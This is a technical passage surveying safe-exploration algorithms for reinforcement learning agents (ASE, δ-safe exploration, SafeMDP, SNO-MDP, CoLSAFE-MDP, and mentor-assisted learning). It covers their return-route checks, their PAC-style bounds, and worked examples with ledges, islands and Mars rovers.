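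The explore policy takes the agent to the pairs it should practise. ASE finds this policy by solving a separate planning problem that assigns a reward of 1 to those pairs, 0 to all other certified pairs, and minus infinity to anything outside the certified set. ASE finds the switch policy by solving a similar problem with the reward of 1 on the goal route, so this policy brings the agent back to that route after practising.

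The rule for choosing among them is short:

- If any part of the goal route lies outside the certified set, follow the explore policy.
- If the whole route lies inside the certified set and the agent is on it, follow the goal policy.
- If the whole route lies inside the certified set and the agent is somewhere else, follow the switch policy.

The agent also needs the switch policy after an unlucky move. Suppose an action on the route makes the agent slip one time in a hundred, and the optimistic estimate omits the slip. After a slip, the agent is off the route but still inside the certified set, because certification covers every possible next state. The switch policy then leads it back.

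ASE thus uses the same confidence intervals optimistically to choose what the agent tries to prove safe, and cautiously to choose what it does. Before the agent has practised, the interval for the jump is wide enough to include a jump that always succeeds, so the goal policy plans to cross to the island and jump. The interval also leaves open where a missed jump ends, so the certification test keeps the agent at home. *ActSafe*, a later method that learns a probabilistic model of its environment, similarly plans optimistically about the unknown dynamics and pessimistically about the safety constraints.

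### Looking for a return route the agent does not yet know

To certify a state-action pair at the edge of its certified set, the agent needs a safe return route from there. It must learn how the actions along a route behave before it can tell whether the route is safe, but it needs some idea of the route to choose which actions to learn about. Practising everything would avoid this circularity but would take far too long in a large environment.

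ASE searches outward from the edge, since every return route has to start there. Algorithm 3 of Roderick and colleagues finds the edge and Algorithm 4 carries out the search:

1. Compute the goal route. If all of it lies in the certified set, there is nothing to practise.
2. Otherwise, find the edge pairs, where the route first leaves the certified set.
3. Check whether the agent could still learn something about the edge pairs by practising similar pairs inside the certified set. If so, practise those.
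4. If not, check the pairs available in the states that the edge pairs can lead to, then the pairs one step beyond those, and so on. Stop at the first distance where there is something to learn.
5. If the search ends without finding anything to practise, mark the edge pairs as unsafe, compute a new goal route without them, and start again.

This breadth-first search examines everything at one distance before moving further out. The agent never has to guess the return route. If a safe return route exists but the agent has not certified it, the interval for at least one pair on that route is still too wide. Assumption 5 guarantees that the certified set contains a close enough analogue of that pair, so the search finds either that pair or another uncertain pair at least as close to the edge. After enough practice, the whole route passes the certification test.

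The same argument justifies marking pairs as unsafe. When the search finds nothing, every pair that a return route could use is already known well enough, yet the certification test has not found a route, so under Assumption 5 no safe route exists.

The next table shows how ASE handles the ledge example, with γ = 0.9, ε = 1, τ = 0.2 and practice jumps that behave exactly like real ones. As before, the agent knows every outcome except where a missed jump ends.

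| | World A (a missed jump ends on the island) | World B (a missed jump ends in the pit) |
|---|---|---|
| First goal route | cross, jump, work | cross, jump, work |
| Edge pair | cross | cross |
| What the search finds | the jump, which the agent can practise at the ledge | the jump, which the agent can practise at the ledge |
| Practice jumps | about 5,400 | about 5,400 |
| Steps spent practising | about 14,000 | about 16,000 |
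| Result | the agent certifies the whole route | the agent marks the crossing as unsafe |
| New behaviour | cross, jump and work | stay at home |

The agent needs 5,400 practice jumps here, rather than the 4,300 calculated earlier for a whole run, because the theorem below lets it record more tries of each pair, which requires a smaller chance of error for each interval. A successful practice jump takes three steps: the jump, the walk home from the landing pad and the return to the ledge. A missed jump takes one step in world A, where the agent stays on the ledge, and three in world B, where it has to leave the net.

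In world A, almost all of the 14,000 steps are poor, because the agent earns nothing while the safe-optimal policy has a value of 7.90 from home. In world B, none of the 16,000 steps is poor at ε = 1. The safe-optimal policy there stays at home, which is worth only 1, so an agent that earns nothing falls short by no more than ε. The agent does the same kind of work in both worlds, but its steps count as poor only where the safe-optimal policy would gain more than ε over it.

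World B also shows that ASE can practise more than it needs to. A single fall into the net is enough to show that the real jump is unsafe, but ASE keeps jumping because it uses the width of the interval to decide when to stop. The label "unsafe" is also misleading for the crossing, since it means only that the agent has found no certain way back.

### What guidance saves

Suppose home has paths to ten islands, each with its own kind of jump and its own practice ledge. An agent that expanded its certified set in every direction would need about 140,000 steps to practise all ten jumps. ASE is given the rewards in advance, so it starts with the island with the highest reward. If the jump there proves safe, ASE needs only about 14,000 steps, because it never practises the other nine.

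If that jump turns out to be unsafe, ASE plans a route to the next best island and practises again. In the worst case, the only safe island is the least rewarding one, and ASE practises for all ten before reaching it. Guidance therefore helps most when rewards differ widely and promising routes are usually safe.

The search for a return route is less selective than the choice of goal, because it uses distance from the edge and not how likely a pair is to lead home. If an island has thirty exits, all one step from the shore, the search lists all thirty at once. The agent may finish practising many of them before it has the evidence for the one that leads back. A designer who knew which exit was most promising could have the agent practise it first without weakening the safety guarantee, since certification does not depend on the order of practice.

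### Why travelling time enters the bound

An ordinary PAC-MDP agent can ignore unknown pairs that are too far away to affect its value. At γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, these are pairs more than about 23 steps away.

A safe agent cannot ignore distant places in this way, because the evidence it needs may be much further away than the reward. If the practice ledge were 1,000 steps from home, a reward there would count for practically nothing at γ = 0.9. But the agent would still need to practise there to certify a jump only two steps from home, and every step it took before it had that proof would be poor in world A. If the way back from the landing pad to the ledge also led through home, the 5,400 practice jumps would take about 8.6 million steps, nearly all of them walking.

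Roderick and colleagues therefore include a communication time, H_com, in their bound. It is the time within which the agent can get from any state in a communicating set to any other without leaving the set, using a policy suited to the trip. Because movement is random, the agent only has to arrive within that time with some reasonable fixed probability, such as one half. H_com resembles the diameter D in the regret bounds of Jaksch and colleagues, except that the trips must stay within a given set.

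They also assume that H_com is at most polynomial in the number of states, which a communicating set does not guarantee. Suppose a corridor has seven states, and each attempt to move forward succeeds with probability 0.2 and otherwise sends the agent back to the start. The agent will eventually reach the far end, but it needs six successes in a row, which takes about 19,500 steps on average. Each additional state multiplies that time by about five. If a corridor like this separated home from the practice ledge, no method of choosing what to practise could keep the number of poor steps polynomial.

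### Theorem 1

Theorem 1 states that ASE is Safe-PAC-MDP if the designer's information is correct and the assumptions hold. For any ε and δ above 0 and up to 1, the number of poor steps is at most of the order of

H × m × S × A × (1/(ε(1 − γ))) × ln(1/δ)

H is a time span long enough for planning and travelling, and m is the largest number of tries that ASE records for any pair. The table gives the formulas and their values for the ledge example, with every hidden constant set to one. The example has seven states, up to three actions per state, γ = 0.9, ε = 1, δ = 0.05, τ = 0.2 and a communication time of 5.

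| Quantity | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Time span H | the larger of H_com ln H_com and (1/(1 − γ)) ln(1/(ε(1 − γ))) | 23.0 |
| Required accuracy ε̃ | the smallest of τ, ε(1 − γ)² and 1/H² | 0.0019 |
| Tries per pair m | S/ε̃² + (1/ε̃²) ln(SA/ε̃) | about 4.6 million |
| Poor steps | the bound above | about 66 billion |

The required accuracy ε̃ has three terms, one for each use ASE makes of its estimates. It must be small compared with τ so that the agent finds every possible next state. It must be small compared with ε(1 − γ)² so that the estimated values of goal policies are accurate to within ε, as in Strehl and Littman's analysis of MBIE. The term 1/H² does the same for the explore and switch policies. These have their own discount factor, c^(1/H), where c is a constant of at most 1/4, so that a practice site H steps away still has a weight of c. With c = 1/4 and H = 23, the discount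 factor is about 0.94.

In the ledge example, 1/H² is the smallest of the three, so the accuracy needed for travelling determines m. The bound then grows roughly as H⁵, because m contains 1/ε̃², which is H⁴, and the bound multiplies m by H. A poster by Roderick and colleagues gives a short form of the theorem in which H is the communication time. With H = 5 and the other formulas unchanged, the bound would be about 460 million poor steps instead of 66 billion, so anyone calculating it should use the full version.

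At one step per second, 66 billion steps take about 2,100 years. The agent in world A had practised enough after about 14,000 steps, almost five million times fewer. Part of the difference arises because the agent in the example has to learn about only one action, while the theorem allows for learning about all 21 possible pairs. Most of it comes from worst-case reasoning at every stage of the proof. Roderick and colleagues do not claim that their bound is tight. The bound shows that the number of poor steps is finite and how it can grow with the size of the problem, but it is useless for estimating how long a particular robot will take to learn.

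### Why the theorem holds

The proof combines the argument for MBIE with a separate argument about safety. It has five steps.

1. **The intervals are correct.** ASE stops recording a pair after m tries, so it computes at most S × A × m intervals. These share half the permitted error, so the chance that any of them is ever wrong is at most δ/2.

2. **The agent stays safe.** The starting safe set is closed and contains no dangerous pair. If the intervals are correct, every pair that ASE adds is harmless and returnable, and the enlarged set is still closed. All three policies use only certified pairs whenever the agent follows them, so it never leaves the set. By induction, this is true at every step.

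3. **The goal route is worth aiming for.** ASE marks a pair as unsafe only if it is not returnable, so the safe-optimal policy remains available to the goal planner. The planner uses favourable probabilities and picks the best policy it can find. The value it computes is therefore at least as high as that of the safe-optimal policy, apart from small errors.

4. **The agent never gets stuck.** The certified set stays communicating as it grows, because every pair that ASE adds comes with a way back. The agent can therefore reach anything it needs to practise, and can get back to the goal route afterwards, in a time that depends on H_com.

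5. **Poor steps lead to learning.** When the agent follows the explore policy, it has a reasonable chance of practising a useful pair within about H steps. When it follows the goal policy, it is either near-optimal or has some chance of learning something, as in the R-MAX proof. Both kinds of learning must end, because no pair has more than m useful tries.

The formula for poor steps follows from the last step. The agent can make at most S × A × m useful tries, and each stretch of about H steps on the goal policy may have only a small chance of including one. With rewards of at most 1, value cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ), so a shortfall of ε requires the chance of a useful try to be at least roughly ε(1 − γ). This is 0.1 in the example, so each useful try may take ten stretches on average. The factor ln(1/δ) allows for runs with worse luck than average, and the remaining δ/2 covers the few runs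 with even worse luck than that.

An agent on a false safe island would fail at the fourth step because it could not reach the place where it had to practise.

The third and fifth steps depend on Assumption 5, but the second does not, so a missing analogue can make the agent miss reward without putting it in danger.

### Experiments in two simulated environments

Roderick and colleagues tested ASE on the grid of islands and on the platform game with concrete and ice, running five trials in each. They counted a step as poor if the agent fell short by more than ε = 0.01. They compared ASE with safe agents that could use only certified pairs and with three ordinary learners: MBIE, R-MAX and ε-greedy, which usually takes the action with the highest estimated value but sometimes picks one at random. The table gives the average number of unsafe states the agents entered.

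| Agent | Island grid | Platform game |
|---|---|---|
| ASE and the other safe agents | 0 | 0 |
| MBIE | 85 | 83 |
| R-MAX | 5,016 | 542 |
| ε-greedy | 915 | 768 |

MBIE entered the fewest unsafe states of the three ordinary learners in both environments, which is consistent with its more selective exploration. R-MAX entered 59 times as many as MBIE on the grid and 6.5 times as many in the platform game. But even 83 entries is far too many if the first accident destroys the robot. An agent can have thousands of accidents only in a simulation that lets it continue after each one.

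The other safe agents also had no accidents, so the certified set keeps the agent safe, while ASE's way of choosing what to practise affects the number of poor steps. On their poster, Roderick and colleagues plot each agent's cumulative poor steps during training and report that ASE takes far fewer than the other safe algorithms. One of these, Safe R-MAX, explores as R-MAX does but within the limits of safety. It does not prioritise the terrain on the way to the goal, whereas ASE expands its certified set in that direction.

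This comparison is good evidence that guidance can greatly reduce practice when much of the environment is irrelevant to the goal, but we can't infer much from it about how often that is the case. Guidance should work best in environments like these two, where the goal is clear and the agents know all the rewards in advance. An environment where the most rewarding routes keep turning out to be unsafe would be a harder test.

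Five trials without an accident are weak statistical evidence of safety. An agent with a 45 per cent chance of an accident in each run would complete five independent runs without one about one time in twenty. The proof is a stronger reason to expect no accidents, and it applies because the analogies in both environments were correct. The trials mainly show that the algorithm works as intended when its assumptions are true.

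The experiments also don't test the numbers in Theorem 1. With ε = 0.01, and again with hidden constants set to one, the formulas give about 1.9 billion tries per pair and 8 quadrillion poor steps even for the seven-state ledge example. No simulation could run that long. Anyone who uses ASE has to choose a much smaller m, and the theorem as stated then no longer guarantees near-optimal behaviour.

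The environments also had to be small, because ASE stores separate counts for every state-action pair and needs a distance between every two of these pairs. A robot with 10,000 states and five actions per state has 50,000 pairs, so the designer would have to specify about 1.25 billion distances or derive them from a general rule about which situations are alike.

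## Return checks under other assumptions

ASE suits a designer who knows which actions are dangerous but not where actions lead. The designer of a Mars rover often has the opposite problem. A command to move one square north has a predictable result, but nobody knows which squares are too steep until the rover gets close to them. Earlier and later methods also require a way back, but they assume different prior knowledge and so check for a return path differently.

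### Coming home with a chosen probability

Moldovan and Abbeel give their agent a belief, meaning a probability distribution over the environments it might be in. In the ski area, the belief might give equal weight to a valley with a track back to the lift and a valley without one. The agent starts from a home state and follows an outbound policy until someone recalls it at a random time T, when it switches to a return policy. The outbound policy is "δ-safe" if a return policy exists for which

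P(the agent gets home after the recall) ≥ δ

The probability is taken over the belief, the randomness of the moves and the time of the recall. The user chooses the safety level δ. A higher δ is safer here, whereas in Safe-PAC-MDP δ is the accepted chance of failure. The recall comes at each step with probability 1 − γ, so at γ = 0.99 the agent has about 100 steps on average before it must turn back.

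The only requirement is that the agent can get home. A crash counts as a failure because a crashed helicopter can't fly home, and entering a harmless valley with no exit counts as the same failure. An action that does damage is still allowed if the agent can get home afterwards. On the ridge above the ski area, for example, the dangerous jump lands at the foot of the lift, so a skier could take the ridge path at a safety level of 1. Moldovan and Abbeel note that a designer can add other limits, such as one on the probability of ever leaving a listed set of safe state-action pairs.

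### Why the exact check is hard to compute

Deciding whether an outbound trip is δ-safe is NP-hard in general, which means that a fast method for it would also solve a large family of problems for which nobody knows a fast method. Moldovan and Abbeel show this with one member of that family, 3SAT, which asks whether a logical formula such as

(A or B or C) and (not A or B or D)

can be true. They turn each bracket into a stage of the journey home. At each stage, the agent must choose one of three corridors, and a corridor is a dead end unless its statement is true. The agent believes that every combination of true and false statements is equally likely. It has some chance of getting home only if it can choose a corridor at every stage so that all of its choices could be open together. That is possible exactly when the formula can be true. A route through "A" at the first stage and "not A"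 at the second never works, although each corridor is open half the time.

The exact test is difficult because a single fact can affect several places at once. Safe learning depends on such facts, since an agent can learn about a place before visiting it only if what it sees elsewhere is relevant there. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore keep these connections between places and use a simpler, stricter test instead.

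Planning in the average environment is the simplest shortcut, but it can overestimate the chance of returning safely. Suppose a rover is about to drop into a square of unknown height, and it could climb out at four of the five possible heights. If all five are equally likely, the drop is safe with probability 0.8. In the average environment, each attempt to climb out succeeds with probability 0.8 and the rover can retry after a failure, so it eventually gets home with probability 1. The height of a real ledge doesn't change between attempts, so if the ledge is too high for the first attempt, every retry will fail too.

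Moldovan and Abbeel correct the average environment by adding a penalty to every action with an uncertain result. For a climb that is possible with probability p, the penalty is 2p(1 − p), or 0.32 here. The estimated chance v of getting home then satisfies

v = 0.8 − 0.32 + 0.2v

which gives v = 0.6. This is below the true value of 0.8, and they prove that the corrected estimate is never too high. It puts the chance of failure at 0.4, twice the real one, and they report the same factor of two in their grid experiments. The penalty disappears once the agent knows whether the climb is possible.

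The agent can now solve two ordinary planning problems. It first finds the best return policy in the corrected environment, then the best exploration policy whose estimated chance of return is high enough. On a grid of 50 by 100 squares, this took about 6 seconds per step at a safety level of 0.98, compared with 1.6 seconds for exploring without the constraint.

The safety level applies to each plan, not to the whole run. After every step, the agent updates its belief and plans again, with its current state as the new home. In the worst case, each of 100 successive plans could carry the full 2 per cent risk that the safety level allows. If these risks were independent, the agent would have only a 13 per cent chance of still being able to return to where it began.

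### Can a list of safe actions be enough?

Roderick and colleagues define safety through sets of state-action pairs. Nine years earlier, Moldovan and Abbeel had argued that this cannot work in general. In their example, a safe policy and an unsafe one use the same action, and safety depends on how often the agent takes the risk.

The side slope in the ski area has the same property. Each run has a 5 per cent chance of ending in the valley. A skier who takes it four times can still get back to the lift with probability 0.81, and a fifth run lowers that to 0.77. At a safety level of 0.8, four runs are safe and five are not, so a list that either permits or forbids the side slope cannot express the rule. Moldovan and Abbeel conclude that safety should be a property of policies.

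The objection does not hold when return must have probability 1. An action that could leave the agent unable to return is then forbidden from the first try, and any other action stays safe however often the agent repeats it. A policy that uses only returnable state-action pairs can always get back, while one that ever uses another pair might not, so a rule about policies would add nothing to the list of pairs.

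Another of their objections still holds when the agent must return with probability 1. The agent needs one return policy that works in every environment it has not ruled out, as their example of a way back through one of two places shows. ASE meets this requirement because it certifies a route only after finding the exact support of every state-action pair on it. Whether a policy returns with probability 1 depends only on these supports, so a route that works in one remaining environment works in all of them.

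Moldovan and Abbeel consider certainty too strict a requirement for most real systems, because some unlucky sequence of events would nearly always break them. ASE can require certainty only because the designer supplies τ and accepts a small chance of error.

### How a rover explored at different safety levels

Moldovan and Abbeel simulated a rover for 15,000 steps on a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars, divided into 20 m squares. They judged success by entropy, a measure of the rover's total uncertainty about the heights on the map.

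| Safety level | Reduction in entropy |
|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |
| no constraint | 3,214 |

The rover with no safety constraint soon got stuck in a crater and learned the least. With a safety level of 0.98, the rover learned more than twice as much, and with 0.70 it learned eleven times as much as the unconstrained rover. A rover that used the average environment without the penalty did as badly at 0.98 as the unconstrained one, so the mistake about climbing out of a square matters in practice.

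At a safety level of 1, the rover could not explore, because its belief about each height was a normal distribution, which always leaves some probability of an impassable slope.

These results show that a return check can help a rover explore more as well as protect it, at least on terrain with craters. They are weaker evidence about safety, because the reduction in entropy does not show whether the rover at 0.70 could still get home at the end. Moldovan and Abbeel also prove nothing about reward. Their method can use any of the common exploration bonuses, but the usual guarantees for those bonuses assume ergodicity.

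### Known moves and unknown danger

*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* introduced SafeMDP, an algorithm for a rover when the destination of each move is known exactly but the safety of each square is not. Every square has a safety value, such as how far its slope is below the steepest the rover can handle, and the rover must stay on squares where this value is at least h. It can measure the value only at its current square, and with some error.

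A Gaussian process is a statistical model that uses such measurements to predict the value everywhere else, with a margin of error that grows with distance. The designer also supplies a limit L on how much the safety value can change from one square to the next. If the rover has shown that the value at one square is at least l, then a square at distance d has a value of at least l − L × d, and it is safe if l − L × d is at least h. The smoothness of the terrain lets the rover prove a square safe before visiting it, as analogies do for ASE.

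Safety alone is not enough, so SafeMDP also uses two operators on sets of squares:

- **Reachability.** R_reach(S) contains S and every square one move away from it.
- **Returnability.** R_ret(S, T) contains T and every square in S from which one move leads into T. Applying the operator again adds squares two moves away, then three, until nothing changes.

The rover updates its certified set by keeping the proved-safe squares that it can reach in one move from the old set and from which it can return to that set through proved-safe squares.

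A small map shows how the two operators interact. Squares A, B, C and G form the top row from left to right, and F, E and D lie below A, B and C. The rover can move both ways between A and B. All other moves go one way, from B to C to D to E to F and back to A, and from C into G, a crater with a harmless floor and no exit. Suppose h = 0 and L = 1, distance is measured in squares along the grid, and the rover starts with only A certified.

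| Latest evidence | Proved safe | Proved safe, with a proven way back | New certified set |
|---|---|---|---|
| value at A is at least 1 | A, B, F | A, B, F | A, B |
| value at B is at least 1 | A, B, C, E, F | A, B, E, F | A, B |
| more measurements at B show at least 2 | all seven | all except G | A, B, C |
| nothing new | all seven | all except G | A, B, C, D |

In the second row, the rover knows that C is safe and could drive there in one move. It stays out because the way back from C leads through D, which it has not yet proved safe, so C is a false safe island at that point. While safely in B, the rover measures B again, narrows its margin of error and proves D safe, so it can now drive the whole loop. It adds E and F in the next two rounds, since the reachability operator moves out only one square at a time, but it never adds G.

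The main theorem guarantees, with probability at least 1 − δ, that SafeMDP never visits an unsafe square and that, after finitely many measurements, it has certified every square that a careful rover could determine is safe to within a tolerance ε. The rover may miss squares that are only just safe, and any squares it can reach only through them.

*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* also tests SafeMDP without each part of the check. In 525 rounds on 120 by 70 metres of Martian terrain with a crater in one corner, the full algorithm explored more than 80 per cent of the safe area it could reach. A version that required safety but no way back soon reached a place with no safe path to its next target. A version that required a way back but ignored the slope treated every square as reachable, so it always found a way back, and it drove over the crater's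 edge and tried an unsafe move. A version that had both checks but did not seek measurements likely to enlarge the certified set stayed safe but explored only a small part of the area.

The experiment supports the design of the algorithm but not the numbers in its theorem. With δ = 0.05, the theorem would require a margin of error of at least 480 standard deviations by the last round. Because the cautious version explores too slowly, the researchers fixed the setting that controls this margin at 2, which by their formula gives about 1.4 standard deviations. They say this setting aims for safety in each round rather than over all rounds together.

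### Why a complete map is not near-optimal behaviour

SafeMDP's theorem is about which squares the rover certifies, in a task that has no rewards. Certifying the whole loop therefore doesn't show which squares are worth visiting. The theorem also limits the number of measurements but not the number of moves, and the rover may have to cross the map between measurements. To bound the number of poor steps, an algorithm would have to count those moves and then use the map to earn reward.

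Wachi and Sui (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, add an unknown reward at each square. Their algorithm, SNO-MDP, first expands the certified set in almost the same way as SafeMDP, then stops expanding and looks for reward inside that set, using optimistic estimates as MBIE does. They prove that SNO-MDP is near-optimal on all but t\* steps and safe throughout with high probability. They compare it with the best policy within the region that the rover can safely learn about from its starting set, so the guarantee is close in form to Safe-PAC-MDP.

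Two details limit the theorem. The tolerance includes the highest possible value multiplied by the accepted chance of a safety failure, so with rewards up to 1, γ = 0.99 and a 5 per cent chance of failure, it is at least 5 out of a maximum of 100. The number of poor steps also grows with the diameter of the MDP, which Wachi and Sui define over the whole environment. A single crater with no exit makes that diameter infinite, and the bound uninformative, even if the rover never enters it. A corrected version of the theorem would use the distance between certified squares instead.

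Expanding the certified set as far as possible can waste a lot of time, so Wachi and Sui let the rover stop early. At intervals, it plans as if every square that might be safe were safe, using the highest plausible rewards for squares outside the certified set and the lowest plausible rewards for squares inside. If the best plan still keeps the rover inside, further expansion cannot increase the reward, and the rover starts collecting reward instead. They call this test ES². A practical variant, P-ES², also considers how likely each uncertain square is to be safe, but it has no near-optimality theorem.

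They compared the methods on a 40 by 30 grid map of Martian terrain with randomly generated rewards. The table gives each rover's total reward as a share of what a rover with complete knowledge would collect.

| Method | Share of reward | Near-optimality theorem |
|---|---|---|
| SNO-MDP with P-ES² | 0.81 | no |
| SNO-MDP with ES² | 0.78 | yes |
| SafeExpOpt-MDP, an earlier method that seeks reward while it expands | 0.59 | no |
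| SNO-MDP without early stopping | 0.49 | yes |
| SafeMDP | 0.34 | no |

No rover took an unsafe action. The full version of SNO-MDP collected less reward than SafeExpOpt-MDP, which has no near-optimality guarantee. This is because SNO-MDP's guarantee covers only the period after a long exploration phase, while the test measured the whole run. With early stopping, the rover explores only as far as the possible reward justifies. ASE similarly limits its exploration to what serves the route it currently considers best.

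### A cheaper estimate with a fixed error

The computing time for a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of measurements, which is a problem for a rover with a small computer. Murali and colleagues replace the Gaussian process with the Nadaraya-Watson estimator, a weighted average of nearby measurements. Their algorithm, CoLSAFE-MDP, keeps two running totals per square for the estimate and one more for its margin of error. A new measurement changes only the totals of squares within a fixed distance λ, so the time per update doesn't grow as measurements accumulate. The reachability and returnability checks are the same as in SNO-MDP.

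Averaging over neighbours introduces an error that more data cannot remove, because the neighbours really do have different values. The margin of error after N nearby measurements has the form

L × λ + (a term that shrinks roughly as 1/√N)

The first part never shrinks, which is why the theorem's tolerance ε has a minimum of 16 in the published experiments. A smaller λ would lower this minimum, but each estimate would then rest on fewer measurements. Murali and colleagues suggest varying λ in later work.

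The bound on exploration time is already very large at tolerances just above the floor. At the paper's settings, reaching a tolerance of 20 takes 109 measurements per square in the worst case. For an open 40-by-40 grid, with 1,600 squares up to 78 moves apart, the bound is about 14 million moves.

The theorem's comparison with the best safe policy depends on a lemma by Wachi and Sui, which requires the certified set to contain everything the rover could have learned about. Murali and colleagues prove that uncertainty inside the certified set becomes small, but not that the set becomes complete, so their argument supports a comparison only with the best policy inside that set.

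In the test on Martian terrain, CoLSAFE-MDP took 0.8 seconds of computing time to explore, compared with 10.7 seconds for SNO-MDP with early stopping. Its learnt policy earned an average reward of 0.98 per step, against 0.57 for SNO-MDP. SNO-MDP entered an unsafe square once, and CoLSAFE-MDP never did. However, Murali and colleagues had to change SNO-MDP's published settings to reproduce its earlier results, so a single violation is weak evidence about which method is safer.

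They also report that CoLSAFE-MDP certified nearly three times as many squares as SNO-MDP, which certified 674. This cannot be right, even apart from the count that exceeds the size of the map. A sixth of the 1,600 squares are unsafe, so a rover that makes no mistakes can certify at most about 1,333, about twice SNO-MDP's total. The savings in computing time are more reliable because they do not depend on this count.

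### When moves go astray

All three rover algorithms assume that a move always leads to the square shown on the map. On sand or ice, a rover may skid. If each move has a 1 per cent chance of ending in the wrong square, a planned return of 20 moves goes exactly to plan only 82 per cent of the time, and the certificate does not cover the squares beside the path.

Shinde and colleagues extend the return check to this case, for a robot that knows the probabilities of its moves. The robot first finds states with an action that can lead into the certified set S and cannot lead to any state it has not proved safe. It then finds states that lead to those in the same way, and repeats this until it finds no more.

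This first pass can accept places from which return is possible but not guaranteed. Suppose the pit in world B of the ledge example were harmless but still had no exit. The island would then pass, because a jump may reach the far side and every possible landing place is harmless. But a robot that missed the jump would be stuck in the pit permanently.

Shinde and colleagues solve this by repeating the whole search with a stricter condition: the action must now be certain to lead to a state that passed the previous search. The pit did not pass because nothing leads out of it, so jumping is no longer allowed and the island fails the second search. The far side still passes, since the robot could walk home from there. A further check removes the far side because the robot cannot get there from home without crossing the island. This correctly leaves only home.

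Shinde and colleagues define the finished operator to require return with probability 1, so it is as strict as the one ASE uses, even though each step of the search requires only some chance of getting closer to home. In world A, the island passes this test, and the return takes a finite number of steps on average.

The check depends only on which outcomes are possible and which are certain. If a designer sets the chance of a skid at 1 per cent when it is really 10 per cent, returns will be slower than expected, but the certificate remains correct. The certificate fails if the designer leaves out a possible skid. It also depends on the safety estimates, which come from a Gaussian process and hold with high probability at best.

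In their versions for real robots in a continuous space, Shinde and colleagues drop the return check because keeping track of complicated sets takes too much computation. The check would fail anyway, because they assume normally distributed movement errors. These give every landing place some probability, so no action is certain to stay within a safe region. Instead, they require the robot's likely landing places to be safe with high probability. They acknowledge that the robot may then fail to complete its task, as an agent on a false safe island does.

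Another version is for a robot arm that moves among bottles it must not tip over. The arm computes a safe set for each bottle and stays where all the sets overlap. When a bottle moves, its safe set moves with it, and the overlap may lose squares that the return route needed. A certificate that was correct when the arm started can therefore become invalid, which cannot happen with ASE because its environment never changes.

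Both the discrete and the continuous versions explore towards a target, following GoOSE, a method that Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause published in 2019 for moves without randomness. GoOSE takes its targets from any exploration algorithm, safe or not, and expands the certified set only where that helps to reach the next target. Shinde and colleagues rank the uncertain states by how close they are to the target, then take measurements at certified states that could resolve the uncertainty about the highest-ranked ones. Because the return check is separate, a designer who already has a good exploration algorithm can keep it.

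### Choosing a check

The table compares the guarantees. "Moves" refers to what the designer can tell the agent about where its actions lead. The row for Shinde and colleagues' Safe Stochastic Explorer describes its version for discrete states.

| Method | Moves | Random moves allowed? | Safety guarantee | Optimality guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASE | unknown, with analogies | yes | no dangerous action in the whole run, with high probability | near the best returnable policy on all but polynomially many steps |
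| δ-safe exploration | unknown, with a belief | yes | a way home with the chosen probability, for each new plan | none |
| SafeMDP | known | no | no unsafe state in the whole run, with high probability | none, but certifies everything it can learn about |
| SNO-MDP | known | no | as for SafeMDP | near the best policy in the region it can learn about, after exploring |
| CoLSAFE-MDP | known | no | as for SafeMDP | near the best policy in its certified set, with an error floor |
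| Safe Stochastic Explorer | known probabilities | yes | safe states and a certain return, if the safety estimates are right | none; aims to reach a target |

ASE is the only method in the table that handles unknown, random moves and also bounds the number of poor steps. It requires knowledge of which actions are dangerous and analogies for every return route. If the moves are known and reliable, a designer has no reason to accept these requirements, because SNO-MDP with early stopping gives a comparable guarantee and the agent only has to measure its surroundings. CoLSAFE-MDP is worth considering when computing power is limited and the designer can tolerate its larger error.

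Each method fails differently when its input is wrong. If the limit L is too low, a rover will treat a sudden cliff as impossible and certify the ground beyond the edge as safe. If a belief gives too little weight to steep ground, the rover's actual chance of getting home will be lower than the specified safety level. The designer should prefer the method whose assumption is easiest to check on the real system.

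None of the six covers an agent that knows neither where its moves lead nor which states are dangerous. For every step of a return route, such an agent would have to prove where the step can end and that each of those places is safe. A designer can sometimes avoid this by describing the problem differently. Moldovan and Abbeel's paper and the SafeMDP paper both simulate rovers on Martian slopes of unknown steepness. Moldovan and Abbeel treat a slope that is too steep as a move that fails and leaves the rover where it was, so the unknown is in the moves and trying the slope does no harm. In SafeMDP, the attempt may damage the rover, so the unknown is a danger and the rover must prove the slope safe first. The right description depends on whether slipping would damage the real rover.

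## What to do when no return route can be proved

An agent that cannot prove any return route can always stay inside its certified set. It remains safe there and can still be near-optimal among policies that never leave the set, but it may perform much worse than the safe-optimal policy, as when it stays at home in world A of the ledge example.

If no return route can be proved, a designer who wants the agent to explore further needs something other than a proof. Someone can advise the agent or bring it back when it gets stuck. The designer can also give it a cautious fallback policy or accept a limited rate of accidents. Each choice changes what the designer can claim about both reward and safety.

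### Asking a mentor

In the model of Plaut and colleagues, the agent can ask a mentor at any step which action the mentor would take, and it sees the answer before it acts. The agent starts with no knowledge of the environment and learns only from these answers, since the algorithm does not use observed rewards.

The two-world proof doesn't apply when the agent can ask a mentor who knows the island, because the proof requires the agent to observe the same things in both worlds until it first jumps. Such a mentor would jump in world A and stay in world B, so the mentor's answers differ before the agent has taken any risk. If the mentor knew no more than the agent, the answers would be the same in both worlds and the proof would still apply.

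An agent that asked its mentor for help at every step would never become independent. To ask less often, it must apply advice from one state to another. Plaut and colleagues assume that it can do this between similar states, which they call local generalization. If the agent in state s copies the action that the mentor took in state s′, they assume that the probability of a catastrophe differs from that of the mentor's own action in s by at most L times the distance between s and s′, where L is a constant.

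For example, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray usually carry a similar risk of cancer, so advice about one applies to the other. If the risk rises sharply at 3 mm, the assumption fails unless the agent's measure of distance places the two spots far apart. The agent does not need to know L, but it needs a reliable measure of its distance from the nearest familiar state.

At each step, the algorithm works as follows:

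1. It predicts the mentor's action from earlier answers.
2. It finds the nearest state where it asked for help because the situation was unfamiliar and the mentor took that same action.
3. If that state is more than a distance ε away, the agent asks the mentor and copies the answer.
4. Otherwise, it takes the predicted action. It also asks at random from time to time to improve its predictions.

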